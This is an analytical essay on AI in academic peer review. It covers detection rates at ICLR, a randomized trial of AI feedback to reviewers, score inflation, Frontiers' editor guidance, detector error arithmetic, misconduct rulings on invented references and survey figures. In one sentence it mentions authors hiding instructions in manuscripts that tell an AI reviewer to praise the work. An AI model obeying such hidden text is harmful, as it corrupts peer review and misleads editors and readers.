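The best-known estimates of AI use in peer review come from machine learning conferences, many of which publish their reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) recounts how Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his ICLR 2026 paper and asked for help on social media. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, then ran it on all the conference's papers and reviews. Pangram classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some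 AI involvement in more than half.

Most of these flags are probably correct. When Pangram tested the detector on ICLR 2022 reviews, written before ChatGPT existed, it classified none as fully AI-generated and wrongly labelled only about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI. Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, and people may write differently now, but neither is likely to explain a rate of 21%.

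It is less clear what "fully AI-generated" means for a review's quality, because this detector, like those used on papers, examines only the wording. One reviewer might submit whatever a chatbot writes, while another might spend six hours reading the paper and then have a chatbot turn her 20 bullet points into prose. The detector may classify both reviews the same way, although only the first reviewer left the chatbot to judge the paper.

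Earlier estimates were lower. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 10.6% for ICLR 2024, and *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites one of at least 15.8% from another analysis of ICLR reviews. Both estimates include AI-assisted reviews, not only fully AI-generated ones, so the increase to 2026 may be larger than the percentages suggest. But the studies used different methods, so an exact growth rate would be meaningless.

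None of this measures reviewing at Frontiers, which doesn't appear to have published how many of its reviewers declare using AIRA Review Guide. Medical or ecological journals may have lower rates of AI use, because machine learning researchers are unusually familiar with chatbots and conferences with thousands of submissions put reviewers under heavy time pressure. But the growth isn't limited to one conference. RST Journal's *The Rise of AI-Generated Peer Reviews* cites data from the 2025 peer review congress in Chicago that show a steep rise in reviewers' use of AI.

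### The ICLR 2025 trial

Prevalence figures don't measure whether AI makes reviews better or worse. Thakkar and colleagues tested this in a large randomized trial at ICLR 2025, but only for a narrow use of AI. Their system read a finished review along with the paper and suggested improvements to the reviewer. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. They designed it not to add new criticisms of the paper.

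The researchers randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. The system consisted of five language models working in sequence:

1. Two models separately drafted suggestions.
2. A third merged the drafts.
3. A fourth removed inaccurate or trivial points.
4. A fifth put the result into a standard format.

The system posted feedback only if it passed four automated reliability tests. Reviewers received it about an hour after submitting a review and could ignore it. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model. After receiving feedback that the paper already had results for one version of Llama, the reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer version.

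The system gave feedback on 18,946 reviews. Reviewers updated 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That figure overstates the system's overall benefit, because the pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted most of its suggestions. Across the whole trial, reviewers adopted 17.7% of the suggestions.

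The widely quoted gain of 80 words per review is an average for reviewers who updated their reviews after receiving feedback. These reviewers chose to update and may have been more diligent anyway, so the fair comparison is between everyone selected for feedback and everyone in the control group. That difference was only 14 words, and longer reviews aren't necessarily more accurate. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been in the feedback group, which suggests slightly more discussion.

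The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The feedback made some reviews clearer without noticeably changing the decisions.

The trial is good evidence for AI that comments on a reviewer's draft, but much weaker evidence for AIRA Review Guide, which answers questions about the manuscript and so can introduce false claims about the science. The trial's system also rarely commented on misunderstandings, because the researchers required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage. AIRA could also quote the manuscript whenever it makes a claim about it, so that reviewers can check those claims much faster.

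### Finding errors and inflating scores

AI reviewers often raise the same points as human reviewers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* describes a study by Liang and colleagues in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with those of human reviewers by 30.9% for papers in Nature journals and 39.2% for ICLR papers. Comments from two human reviewers overlap about as much. Of 308 researchers who received GPT-4's feedback on their own papers, 57.4% found it helpful.

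AI and human reviewers can make the same comments and still miss a paper's errors. For example, both might say "the sample is small", which fits many papers, without noticing a wrong confidence interval. Thakkar and colleagues cite a study in which 60% of GPT-4's comments were generic. A system in which several models worked together reduced the share to 29%.

A better test is to put a known error into a paper and see whether the model finds it. Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah did this in 2023 with 13 short computer science papers, and GPT-4 found the error in seven. Current models are far more capable, so this result is a poor guide to what they would catch. The method is still the right one, because reviewers and editors need to know how often a model finds real errors.

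Evidence suggests that AI-assisted reviews are more lenient in their scores. In *The AI Review Lottery* (2025), Russo Latona and colleagues compared pairs of reviews that gave the same ICLR 2024 paper different scores, where one review was AI-assisted and the other wasn't. The AI-assisted review gave the higher score in 53.4% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Borderline papers with an AI-assisted review were also 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. The researchers didn't assign AI at random, so reviewers who use it may simply be more generous. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* also lists rating inflation as a risk, particularly when a model drafts the full review or works without safeguards.

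The ICLR 2025 trial found no significant change in acceptance. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the trial's system wasn't given the reviewers' scores and worked only on the text of their reviews. The effect of AI may depend more on how a reviewer uses it than on whether she uses it.

Authors can also try to manipulate AI reviewers, for example by hiding instructions in a manuscript that tell the model to praise it.

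Frontiers could test its own assistant for both problems. It could add errors to copies of published papers, ask volunteers to review them with or without AIRA Review Guide, and count the errors each group finds. It could also offer the tool to a random half of reviewers on real submissions and compare their recommendations with those of the other half. Thakkar and colleagues' system cost about 50 cents per review, so the cost of the AI is unlikely to prevent these tests.

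## Overseeing AI use as a handling editor

The handling editor judges the reviewers' reports, decides what happens to the manuscript and deals with any suspected misuse of AI. Frontiers' instructions to editors on AI are in the handling-editor version of *AIRA Review Guide*, which predates the April release. The general *Review guidelines for editors* cover the editor's other duties.

Editors follow the same confidentiality rule as reviewers, so they can't put manuscripts or reviewer reports into external tools. Frontiers allows them to use only AIRA Review Guide, but it describes the tool as part of the "Reviewer" tab and doesn't explain how an editor would use it. Some editors at other publishers may be allowed even less. One complained in a comment under Vicario's article that editors aren't allowed to use AI even to check formatting and references in systems that protect the data.

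### Checking what authors declared

The editor checks the acknowledgements and methods section to see whether the authors used AI, and for what. She then judges whether their use of it compromised the originality or accuracy of the data, or breached ethical standards. If she isn't sure, she asks Frontiers' peer review team.

The editor can find the declaration in a minute, but she needs more information to judge how AI use affected the data. In the study of 312 clinic patients, the authors disclose that their statistician tested the AI-written code on data with known answers. The editor can ask for the test data and the result, which the authors should be able to send quickly if they kept an AI-use log.

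She can also compare the declaration with the paper. If the authors sorted hundreds of patients' comments into six themes but declared AI only for code and language editing, she should ask whether they read every comment themselves or used a model for the sorting and forgot to mention it. The Times Higher Education opinion article *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety* recommends that editors intervene when the declared process doesn't match the scholarly substance.

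Requests for evidence also work when authors have not declared any AI use. For *AI让论文更好写*, an article in China Youth Daily, Wang (2026) interviewed Wu Di, an editor at a Chinese science journal. Wu described manuscripts with fluent but empty prose, and references that look complete but have DOIs that lead nowhere. When a submission raises doubts, the journal asks for raw data, images, analysis code and a statement on AI use. Dishonest authors will find these much harder to produce than a good paragraph, while honest authors can supply them whether or not they used AI.

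### The red flags in a review

Frontiers asks handling editors to watch for reviewers who rely too heavily on AI, and lists four red flags:

- inconsistent or out-of-context phrasing
- repetitive or unnatural language
- unexplained terminology
- excessive "grammatical markers", such as em dashes.

Out-of-context phrasing is the most useful of these signs because it includes text that a reviewer has copied by accident. If a report opens with "Certainly, here is a structured review of the manuscript", there is little doubt that the text came from an AI tool. The other three signs are much weaker. Specialists often use terms without explaining them, and reviewers repeat themselves when rushed.

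Em dashes are a particularly poor sign of AI use. Chatbots have a reputation for overusing them, but so do many professional writers, and word processors insert them automatically. They are also easy to remove. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would obey an instruction to avoid them. An editor who relies on em dashes will miss anyone who gives that instruction and suspect people who simply like using them.

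The red flag "unnatural language" could describe the English of many reviewers who learned it as a second language. They match it if they obey the ban on outside chatbots and submit their own awkward sentences.

Some people can recognize AI text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer tested this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025). They showed 300 English non-fiction articles to five people who often used language models for writing, and the majority verdict was wrong for only one article. People with little experience of these models did about as well as guessing. The experienced readers judged by word choice, but also by formality, originality and clarity.

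That result supports relying on skilled readers more than it supports using a checklist. Frontiers doesn't test which of the two groups its editors belong to, and a short list of signs could make an inexperienced editor more confident but no more accurate. Each article tested was also either human-written or AI-generated, while a review is often a mixture.

Vicario's article shows how confusing a mixture of human and AI writing can be. One reader asked in the comments whether Vicario or a language model had written it, and another agreed that some sentences sounded like AI. An editor of the site replied that the text had been revised several times and was not, or at least not entirely, AI-generated. Vicario had already disclosed under the article that she used Claude to polish a late draft and that the ideas and arguments were human. The readers had probably noticed real signs of AI, but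 they couldn't tell from those signs who had done the thinking.

### What a detector can add

Detection software has a poor record with second-language writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors of the time looked for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer.

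Better detectors now exist. Pangram's classified none of the 2022 ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated, although many of the reviewers presumably wrote in a second language. But accuracy varies between products and kinds of text. The detector applied to JAMA Network Open flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors had disclosed using a language model.

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if few reviews are AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and a publisher runs it on 1,000 reviews:

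| | 20% are AI-written | 2% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written reviews | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 18 |
| Human-written reviews | 800 | 980 |
| Wrong flags | 40 | 49 |
| All flags | 220 | 67 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | 73% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. The results differ because one column has more human-written reviews that it could wrongly flag. An editor therefore can't tell how likely a flag is to be right unless she has some idea of how common AI-written reviews are in her field. Frontiers doesn't appear to publish that figure.

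The false-positive rate matters at least as much. If the detector wrongly flagged only one human review in 1,000, about one of the 19 flags in the second column would be wrong. Pangram found roughly that false-positive rate for its "lightly edited" label, so the table's 5% is too high for the best software, though it is probably too low for a person counting em dashes. If 60% of AI-written reviews and 15% of human ones contained many em dashes, an editor relying on them would suspect 12 AI-written reviews and 147 human ones in the second column.

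An average error rate can also hide differences between groups of reviewers. Suppose half of the 800 human reviews in the first column come from second-language writers, and the detector wrongly flags 9% of theirs and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is still 5%, but 36 of the 40 wrongly flagged reviews are by second-language writers.

A Frontiers editor can't paste a reviewer's report into a commercial detector, because the detector is an external AI tool and the report is confidential. The editor has two AIRA indicators, "review report quality" and "reviewer behaviors", which appear after a reviewer submits a first report. Frontiers doesn't explain in its editor guidelines what the indicators measure or whether they include AI detection.

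A score is also hard to discuss with the writer. Li Tong, a professor at Renmin University of China, told Wang that students given a 70% AI score had asked which sentence AI wrote and what the proof was. Li uses such scores only for reference. Wu's journal does the same and won't reject a manuscript on a score alone.

### Weighing the reviews and deciding

An editor can usually act on a bad review without finding out who wrote it. Frontiers asks her to check that each review is objective, constructive, rigorous, comprehensive and within scope. If a review is too weak to support a decision, she can ask the reviewer for more, replace the reviewer or inform the peer review team.

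Take a second reviewer of the clinic study, who submits a short, polished report that praises the "robust randomised design" and asks for minor revisions. The clinic didn't assign reminders at random, because patients chose to sign up for them. Perhaps a chatbot supplied the phrase, or perhaps the reviewer skimmed the methods section at midnight. The editor could write:

> You describe the study as randomised. Could you tell me where the manuscript says this, and whether the way patients came to receive reminders affects the conclusion?

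When an editor asks about a problem in a review, the reviewer can correct an honest mistake, but one who pasted in a chatbot's answer has to read the paper to reply. If the reply is no better than the review, the editor has a good reason to find another reviewer without accusing anyone of using AI.

She should send this message before opening the interactive stage. Until then, she can write to the reviewer privately through the forum, copying in the peer review team, and the reviewer can still edit the report. Once the stage opens, the authors and other reviewers can read comments in the tabs, so a suspicion posted there could embarrass someone who has done nothing wrong.

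Editors who judge reports by their content can miss a breach of the authors' confidentiality. A reviewer might upload the manuscript to a public chatbot and then write a careful, accurate review that shows no sign of the upload. The red flags are unlikely to reveal it either, so Frontiers mostly has to rely on reviewers to follow the rule or admit that they broke it.

Before accepting a paper, the editor reads the final version, the reviews and the authors' replies. Frontiers makes her responsible for the decision and for her letters to authors, including any part AIRA helped with. Her name appears on the published article, and Frontiers describes this as "publicly certifying" the article as a valid contribution. Two endorsements make a paper eligible for acceptance, but she can still recommend rejection if a serious problem remains.

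She also has to rate each report from one to five stars by the time she decides. Frontiers keeps these ratings internal. It could use them to test its own assistant, AIRA Review Guide, with almost no extra work, by comparing the ratings of reports from reviewers who declared using it with those from reviewers who didn't. The two groups might differ in other ways, but a large gap would be worth investigating.

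### Do editors stop at the checkpoints?

All of this depends on editors noticing a check and doing it, and Frontiers has evidence that many don't. In *Strategic Insights Into Editor Engagement With AI-Assisted Tools*, Waymouth, Slater and colleagues studied an AI-supported ethics check that the company gave its handling editors in 2022. The check flags manuscripts that need further verification during peer review, and either the handling editor or the editorial office can resolve the flag. All five researchers worked for Frontiers when they did the study and wrote it up.

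At first, editors resolved 39% of checks (2,899 of 7,394). By November 2023 their share had fallen to 20% (2,170 of 10,692), leaving the editorial office with the other 80%. From January to March 2024, editors resolved 26% (1,227 of 4,766).

Waymouth and colleagues report that this later rise was not statistically significant. That is surprising, because a simple comparison of the two proportions gives a difference of about 5 percentage points with a standard error of 0.7, which would be highly significant. They don't name their test, but they may have allowed for variation between quarters or for one editor handling many manuscripts. Either adjustment could make the rise much less certain.

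To find out why engagement had dropped, they surveyed 4,627 editors in December 2024, and 725 (16%) answered at least the first question. A third said they were unaware of the check, and only 24% used it on every manuscript. In 67% of the 478 responses from editors who skipped it for some or all manuscripts, the editor said they thought it was the editorial office's job. A few dozen other editors gave a good reason for skipping it, saying their manuscripts had no ethics issues to resolve or didn't need ethical approval.

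Frontiers had emailed existing editors instructions and a detailed guidance document about the check, and had introduced new editors to it in webinars. If a third were still unaware of the check after that, many editors have probably never read the page on AIRA Review Guide, let alone the playbook. Okun's complaint about reviewer invitations fits this pattern, since Frontiers acknowledged that nobody had made it clear to him that he could pause them.

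The expectation that somebody else will do the job may be harder to fix than ignorance. Editors could ignore a flag without obvious consequence because the editorial office could resolve it. The same could happen with AI declarations if an editor assumes that the integrity team has already compared them with the manuscript, while the team assumes that only a specialist could do so. Frontiers could assign the task to one of them and require an answer in the forum before the editor can accept the paper. The forum already blocks acceptance while a reviewer is still active. A compulsory question would at least make editors aware of the check, though some would answer it without checking.

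The study can't show whether more engagement would have led to better decisions. Waymouth and colleagues recorded who resolved each check but not whether that person was right, and the editorial office may be better at resolving them. They recommend more training and monitoring but had no comparison group to test either. The survey probably understates the problem, because editors who ignore a publisher's tools are also likely to ignore its surveys. People may also take more or less interest in AI use than in ethics paperwork.

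Waymouth and colleagues thank Vicario and Ragavooloo for comments on the project, so two of the people who later promoted the April guidance knew about these results. The permission-to-proceed checks rely even more on people choosing to stop, because no editorial office steps in when a researcher skips them.

### Omissions, errors and misconduct

Frontiers tells handling editors to report suspected improper AI use by an author or reviewer to the peer review team immediately. Editors can also report suspected plagiarism or fabricated data to the research integrity team, which follows COPE's guidelines. Neither instruction requires editors to decide whether misconduct occurred.

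On 26 June 2026, Frontiers published *AI in research*, which argues that not every problem involving AI should count as misconduct. Its premise is that AI use in research is now normal but the limits of acceptable use remain unclear. Four days later, Vicario made a related argument, objecting to publishers that cite misconduct as a reason to keep reviewers from using AI.

Under Danish law, fabrication counts as misconduct only if the researcher acted intentionally or with gross negligence and the error was materially important to the research. University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* (2026) describes two rulings in which the national board applied this test to invented references. In one, from February 2025, the board found fabrication in a research application but no misconduct, partly because the accused researchers hadn't written the sections with the invented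 references and had followed their institution's guidelines for reviewing the application.

Three months later the board found that Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen, had committed misconduct. The introduction to a manuscript he had submitted contained ten fictitious passages and references, including a work by "John Doe". The journal's editor noticed them, and Bonde withdrew the manuscript. The board gave weight to the number of fictitious items and his experience as a researcher. Bonde disputes the decision and has asked the board to reopen the case.

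The dispute is partly about whether a reference is data. According to a legal opinion that Bonde requested, background references generally aren't, while Thomas Riis, a law professor at the same university, reads the law more broadly. The question has also come up in the United States, where *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that invented citations may be misconduct when they function as data. The clearest example would be a systematic review, where the cited studies are the evidence and an invented one changes the result. A misconduct finding under US rules requires intentional, knowing or reckless conduct, and findings based on recklessness alone are rare.

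A wrong reference doesn't prove that someone used AI. Sweden's research misconduct committee dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, over allegedly invented references in a book. According to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026), she denied that they were fabricated and blamed the problems on ordinary editing mistakes.

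Handling editors can't see intent, but they can find out what is wrong, how much of the paper depends on it and how the authors respond. For the clinic study, this might lead to three different responses:

| What the editor finds | What she does first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The authors disclosed the code but forgot that AI had polished the abstract | Asks a neutral question about AI use | They add a sentence and the review continues |
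| One of 40 references doesn't exist | Asks them to check every reference and explain the error | They correct the list, and she checks whether any conclusion relied on the invented paper |
| Sixty of the 312 patient records appear to be invented | Stops the review and reports it | The integrity team investigates and may contact the hospital |

COPE's forum suggests a useful tone for raising the omission with authors. In the version given by The Scholarly Kitchen's *From detection to disclosure* (2025), the editor writes that features of the manuscript are consistent with AI assistance and asks the authors whether they used any. She avoids rejecting the paper on suspicion alone, but may reject it if they can't resolve her concerns. At Frontiers she should keep the peer review team informed, since Frontiers' instruction to report suspected improper use has no exception for small omissions.

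Some omissions call for more than an added sentence of disclosure. *Undeclared AI-assisted academic writing as a form of research misconduct* takes a stricter view than Frontiers, arguing that obscuring AI's contribution to ideas or data analysis misrepresents the research. That seems right when the concealment is deliberate. If the clinic's authors had not disclosed that a model sorted the comments, readers could not judge the themes. Before the review continued, the editor would need to see how the authors had checked the sorting.

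The careless error is the hardest to classify because it can overlap with either of the others. *Scientific slop*, a paper on genomics, calls an AI hallucination "accidental fabrication" to distinguish it from deliberate fraud, but the two can look identical on the page. One false reference that supports a background remark is probably an accident. Ten suggest that nobody checked, which may amount to gross negligence under the Danish rule. The authors' AI-use log can help, since a dated record that someone checked the references makes carelessness less likely, while a log written after the editor's question makes it more likely.

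Patient records that appear to be invented are different because the paper's result depends on them, so a corrected version can't fix the problem. The editor should keep the files and correspondence, send them to the research integrity team, and leave the questioning to people with the authority to demand the hospital's original records. The authors still need a chance to answer, because the records could be test data that a researcher made up to check her code and someone merged into the real spreadsheet by mistake.

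## Frontiers' case for changing publishing policy

Frontiers bases its call for new policy on how many researchers already use AI. On the home page of *High-impact AI*, it says the question is whether researchers' use of AI will strengthen science, "not whether researchers will use it". The usage figures come from the December 2025 whitepaper, *Unlocking AI's untapped potential*.

### The whitepaper's survey

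Frontiers surveyed 1,645 active researchers worldwide in May and June 2025. The main finding was that 53% of reviewers use AI tools, which Frontiers reported in a press release titled *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025). Frontiers doesn't explain in the release how it recruited these researchers, how many it invited or how many of them had reviewed a paper.

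*科研与出版领域的负责任创新研究报告* (2025), a copy of the whitepaper on a Chinese report-sharing site, includes the question respondents answered, "How often do you use AI tools when peer reviewing articles?" In the past year, 24% of reviewers had increased their use of AI, but Frontiers describes regular use as limited. One respondent, who had started only about four months earlier, said AI had substantially cut the time each review took.

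| Group | Share using AI | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | 53% | Peer review |
| Reviewers with up to 5 years' experience | 61% | Peer review |
| Reviewers with 15 or more years' experience | 45% | Peer review |
| Researchers in China | 77% | Peer review |
| Researchers in Africa | 66% | Peer review |
| Researchers in Europe | 46% | Peer review |
| Researchers in North America | 31% | Peer review |
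| Early-career researchers | 87% | Research in general |

The 87% is easy to misread because Frontiers lists it in the release beside the peer review figures for China and Africa. NextShark's *Half of peer reviewers now use AI* reported it as the share of early-career researchers who use AI to evaluate manuscripts. Frontiers puts that share at 61% in *AI in peer review* and says these reviewers use AI "regularly". But the figures for junior and senior reviewers fall on either side of 53%, so they probably count any use.

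*New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), from the US standards organization NISO, makes a bigger mistake with the 24% figure. It gives 24% as the share of researchers who had used AI for peer review in 2024. Compared with the 53% figure, that would mean use had more than doubled in a year. Frontiers counted reviewers whose own use had increased, including anyone who went from one AI-assisted review to two.

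According to NISO, 59% used AI to write reports, 29% to summarize findings and 28% to flag misconduct. Since only 53% of reviewers use AI, the 59% must be a share of those users, or about 31% of all reviewers. Around 19% used AI to examine methods, statistics or the logic of an argument, which is about 10% of all reviewers if that figure is also a share of users.

Frontiers groups the obstacles to better use of AI into gaps in trust, training and policy. Researchers worried about inaccurate tools and misuse, and NextShark reports that 75% couldn't tell whether journals themselves use AI. Early-career researchers use AI the most but often get the least formal training, and one told Frontiers, "I don't know what journals allow." An Elsevier survey, *Shaping the researcher of the future*, similarly found that 45% of researchers felt undertrained in AI and only 32% said their institution had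 strong AI governance.

### What the 53% supports

If all 1,645 researchers answered the question and were a random sample of reviewers, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 1,645) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

The true share would then probably be between 50.6% and 55.4%, just enough to justify "most". If only 800 of the 1,645 were reviewers, the margin would be 3.5 points and the range would start below half. The regional figures are even less certain. If 100 respondents were from Africa, the margin on 66% would be about 9 points.

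These margins account only for random sampling error, not for self-selection, which is probably the larger problem. People who use AI may be keener to answer questions about it. If AI users were 2.6 times as likely to respond as other reviewers, a true rate of 30% would produce a survey result of 53%. A larger sample would have the same imbalance. The survey could also understate AI use if reviewers hid a practice that their journals forbid.

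Respondents may also have understood "use" differently. One reviewer might count a grammar checker as an AI tool, while another might count only a chatbot that was given the manuscript. Someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up could reasonably answer "rarely" or "never". Frontiers writes in one place that 53% "have tried" AI and in another that they "now use" it.

### Other surveys

Independent surveys from 2025 found much lower rates of AI use. For *Attitudes and Perceptions Toward the Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Ng, Bhavsar and colleagues surveyed corresponding authors in medical journals who had recently reviewed for one. In the published version, 744 of 1,058 respondents (70.3%) had never used a chatbot for peer review. The survey began in April 2025, a month before Frontiers started its "first large-scale study", though Frontiers' study also covered writing and editing.

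In August 2025, IOP Publishing asked researchers in the physical sciences whether they had ever used AI tools to support their reviewing, and 113 of 348 (32%) said yes. IOP also cites a 2024 Wiley survey with a figure of 12%. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* reports a smaller survey in one field, where only 23 of the 110 respondents who already used generative AI for research had used it in peer review, most of them once or twice, or occasionally.

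| Survey | Respondents | Share who had used AI in peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Wiley, 2024 | Researchers worldwide | 12% |
| Ng and colleagues, 2025 | 1,058 medical reviewers | 30% (chatbots only) |
| Frontiers, 2025 | 1,645 researchers | 53% of reviewers |
| IOP Publishing, 2025 | 348 physical scientists | 32% |
| *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* | 110 users of generative AI | 21% |

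Chance can't explain the 21-point gap between Frontiers' and IOP Publishing's figures. The wording can't either, because IOP's "ever used any AI tools" is at least as broad as Frontiers' question. Geography may explain some of it, since Frontiers found rates from 31% to 77% in different regions, so its total depends on how many people answered from each. But India and China were the most common countries among IOP's respondents, so a mostly American sample doesn't explain IOP's low figure. Differences between fields and in who chose to respond are more likely explanations.

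The lower figures may be no more accurate. IOP Publishing invited 30,570 people, and about 1% replied. Ng and colleagues had a 3.0% response rate, and more than half of their respondents had over ten years' experience, which would lower the result if junior reviewers use AI more. All these surveys are at least a year old, and use has probably grown since. Together they support the claim that by mid-2025 a large minority of reviewers, perhaps half, had used AI for something. They don't show that most reviewers use it routinely, though many readers will take Frontiers' headline to mean that.

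How reviewers use AI matters more for policy than how many use it. Of the 113 AI users in IOP's survey, 73 had put a finished review into an AI tool to improve its grammar and flow, and 46 had used AI to digest or summarize the manuscript. Only six had uploaded a full article and asked for a review. Respondents could choose several answers, but most users seem to have been getting help with reviews they had written themselves. Having AI write the review appears to be more common in machine learning, where text analysis suggests that it wrote a fifth of one year's conference reviews.

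### The five recommendations

In the whitepaper, Frontiers makes recommendations to publishers, research institutions, funders and policymakers, and tool developers. The press release reduces them to five, which would require roughly the following:

| Recommendation | Who would have to do what |
|---|---|
| Mandate transparency about AI use | Publishers would require declarations from authors, reviewers and editors, and disclose their own use of AI |
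| Build AI literacy and training into the research system | Universities would teach it, and funders would help to pay |
| Strengthen integrity and oversight | Publishers and institutions would decide who checks declarations and investigates misuse |
| Improve data provenance and auditability | Developers would document where training data came from and keep records that outsiders can inspect |
| Ensure equitable access to trustworthy tools | Funders, universities and publishers would provide tools to researchers who can't afford them |

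None of these depends on whether the true figure is 53% or 30%. Even if only 30% of reviewers use AI, editors still need to know which ones do, and those reviewers still need to know the rules. The case for training is particularly good because people who don't use AI want training too. In the survey by Ng and colleagues, 59.9% were interested in training on AI for peer review, although 70.8% had never used a chatbot for that purpose.

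Frontiers could carry out some of the recommendations on its own. It develops AI tools as well as publishing journals, so the recommendation on data provenance applies to its tool AIRA, whose training sources it doesn't name. Naming them would also help address the trust gap its survey found.

The recommendations don't settle the hardest question, which is whether reviewers may ask AI to assess a method. Requiring reviewers to declare AI use doesn't answer it. Vicario discussed this question in her June 2026 article for The Scholarly Kitchen.

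### Vicario's argument

Vicario argues in six steps:

1. Fraudsters use AI to produce fake papers on a large scale, so publishers need AI to catch them.
2. Publishers already use it to screen manuscripts for manipulated images, plagiarism, odd citations and signs of paper mills.
3. Reviewers also use it, quietly, to summarize manuscripts, check statistics and code, or improve their writing.
4. Bans don't stop them. They push the use out of sight, where nobody can regulate it.
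5. Funders, universities and publishers have different rules or none, so reviewers have to work out for themselves what is acceptable.
6. COPE and others should therefore agree on shared expectations, which publishers, funders, institutions and STM, a publishers' trade association, would turn into practice.

She wants those expectations to require disclosure of AI use without punishing responsible use, and to make reviewers fully responsible through their agreements with journals. AI could help with summaries, language and structure but not replace judgement on novelty, significance or rigour. Manuscripts would stay out of tools with inadequate privacy standards, and editors could see and audit how reviewers had used AI.

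Publishers use AI to look for fraud, as Frontiers has with AIRA. But a publisher can screen a manuscript for fraud before any reviewer sees it, so the need to catch paper mills is a weak reason to give reviewers AI. A commenter who supports AI in peer review made a similar point under the article. Reviewers don't need to look for plagiarism, and journals should tell them which checks are already done so they can concentrate on questions only specialists can answer.

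Screening and judging also differ in how far anyone can trust the result. Whether two images are copies of each other has a definite answer, so a publisher can measure how often its software is wrong and have staff check each flag. There is no such answer to whether a study is original enough to publish. Many reviewing tasks fall between these two. In the clinic study, recalculating the confidence interval is very much like screening, so Vicario's comparison works for that task. The comparison is of little help in deciding how far the conclusion holds when patients chose to sign up for reminders, because that is a judgement.

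AAAI, a large AI conference, tested AI on whole reviews by giving every main-track paper submitted for 2026 one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 responses to a survey of authors, reviewers and others involved. Reviewers thought the AI reviews raised some points that a person would have had difficulty catching but missed others that a person would probably have caught. Most said the AI review hadn't changed their evaluation of the paper. The survey was voluntary, and respondents rated the reviews by impression rather than by counting known errors. Still, the results favour using AI to supplement human review rather than replace it.

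Widespread use of chatbots in peer review doesn't make the practice acceptable. Nearly half of journal authors don't acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026), but Frontiers concludes that journals should ask for disclosure more clearly, not that they should stop asking. By the same reasoning, widespread use of chatbots in reviewing could justify better enforcement of a ban.

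A rule that a third of reviewers break is hard to enforce and unfair to the two thirds who obey it. It makes sense to drop such a rule where the conduct is harmless, as when a reviewer uses a secure tool to correct the grammar of her own report. But where the conduct harms someone else, as when she uploads an unpublished manuscript to a public chatbot, the problem gets worse as more reviewers do it. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, written for Springer Nature, also say that the question is no longer whether researchers will use AI but how to govern it. That seems right for AI in general, but governing it can still include forbidding particular uses.

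**Do bans drive AI use out of sight?** IOP Publishing concedes that current policies aren't preventing widespread use, even though many publishers forbid it. This shows that some people break the bans, but not that bans fail to reduce use or that permission would bring it into the open. A ban can both reduce use and increase concealment. Suppose that without a ban, 50 of 100 reviewers would use AI and 30 of them would declare it, leaving 20 hidden users. With a ban, 25 might use it and all of them would hide it. The ban would halve AI use but add five hidden users. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm declared and hidden use each do.

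PREreview, a platform where researchers publish reviews of preprints, shows that permitting AI use isn't enough either. It asks reviewers to declare AI use and aims for a clear policy that isn't punitive, much as Vicario recommends. Even so, Sansing (2026) reports in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the platform sometimes finds reviews that seem AI-written but contain no declaration. Other reviewers declare their AI use but publish several reviews very quickly, a problem that disclosure alone doesn't solve.

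Randomly assigning different rules to reviewers would provide better evidence. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) says that direct evidence on how AI policies shape reviews is missing, and aims to provide it through a randomized trial at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, and an anonymous survey of those involved. Frontiers could run a similar trial across its journals to compare its present ban on external tools with a list of approved ones. Publishing the reviews might also help, since participants in an earlier survey of more than 2,000 machine learning researchers said that this can deter people from submitting AI-generated reviews.

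Vicario also overstates how strict existing rules are when she argues against "blanket restrictions". For example, Panda (2026) explains in *Using AI in peer review with confidence* that Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve the language and structure of a report they wrote themselves, but doesn't let them share the manuscript with it. IOP's respondents used AI for this kind of editing more than for anything else. Much of the hidden use may therefore already be allowed at some journals, as long as reviewers disclose it.

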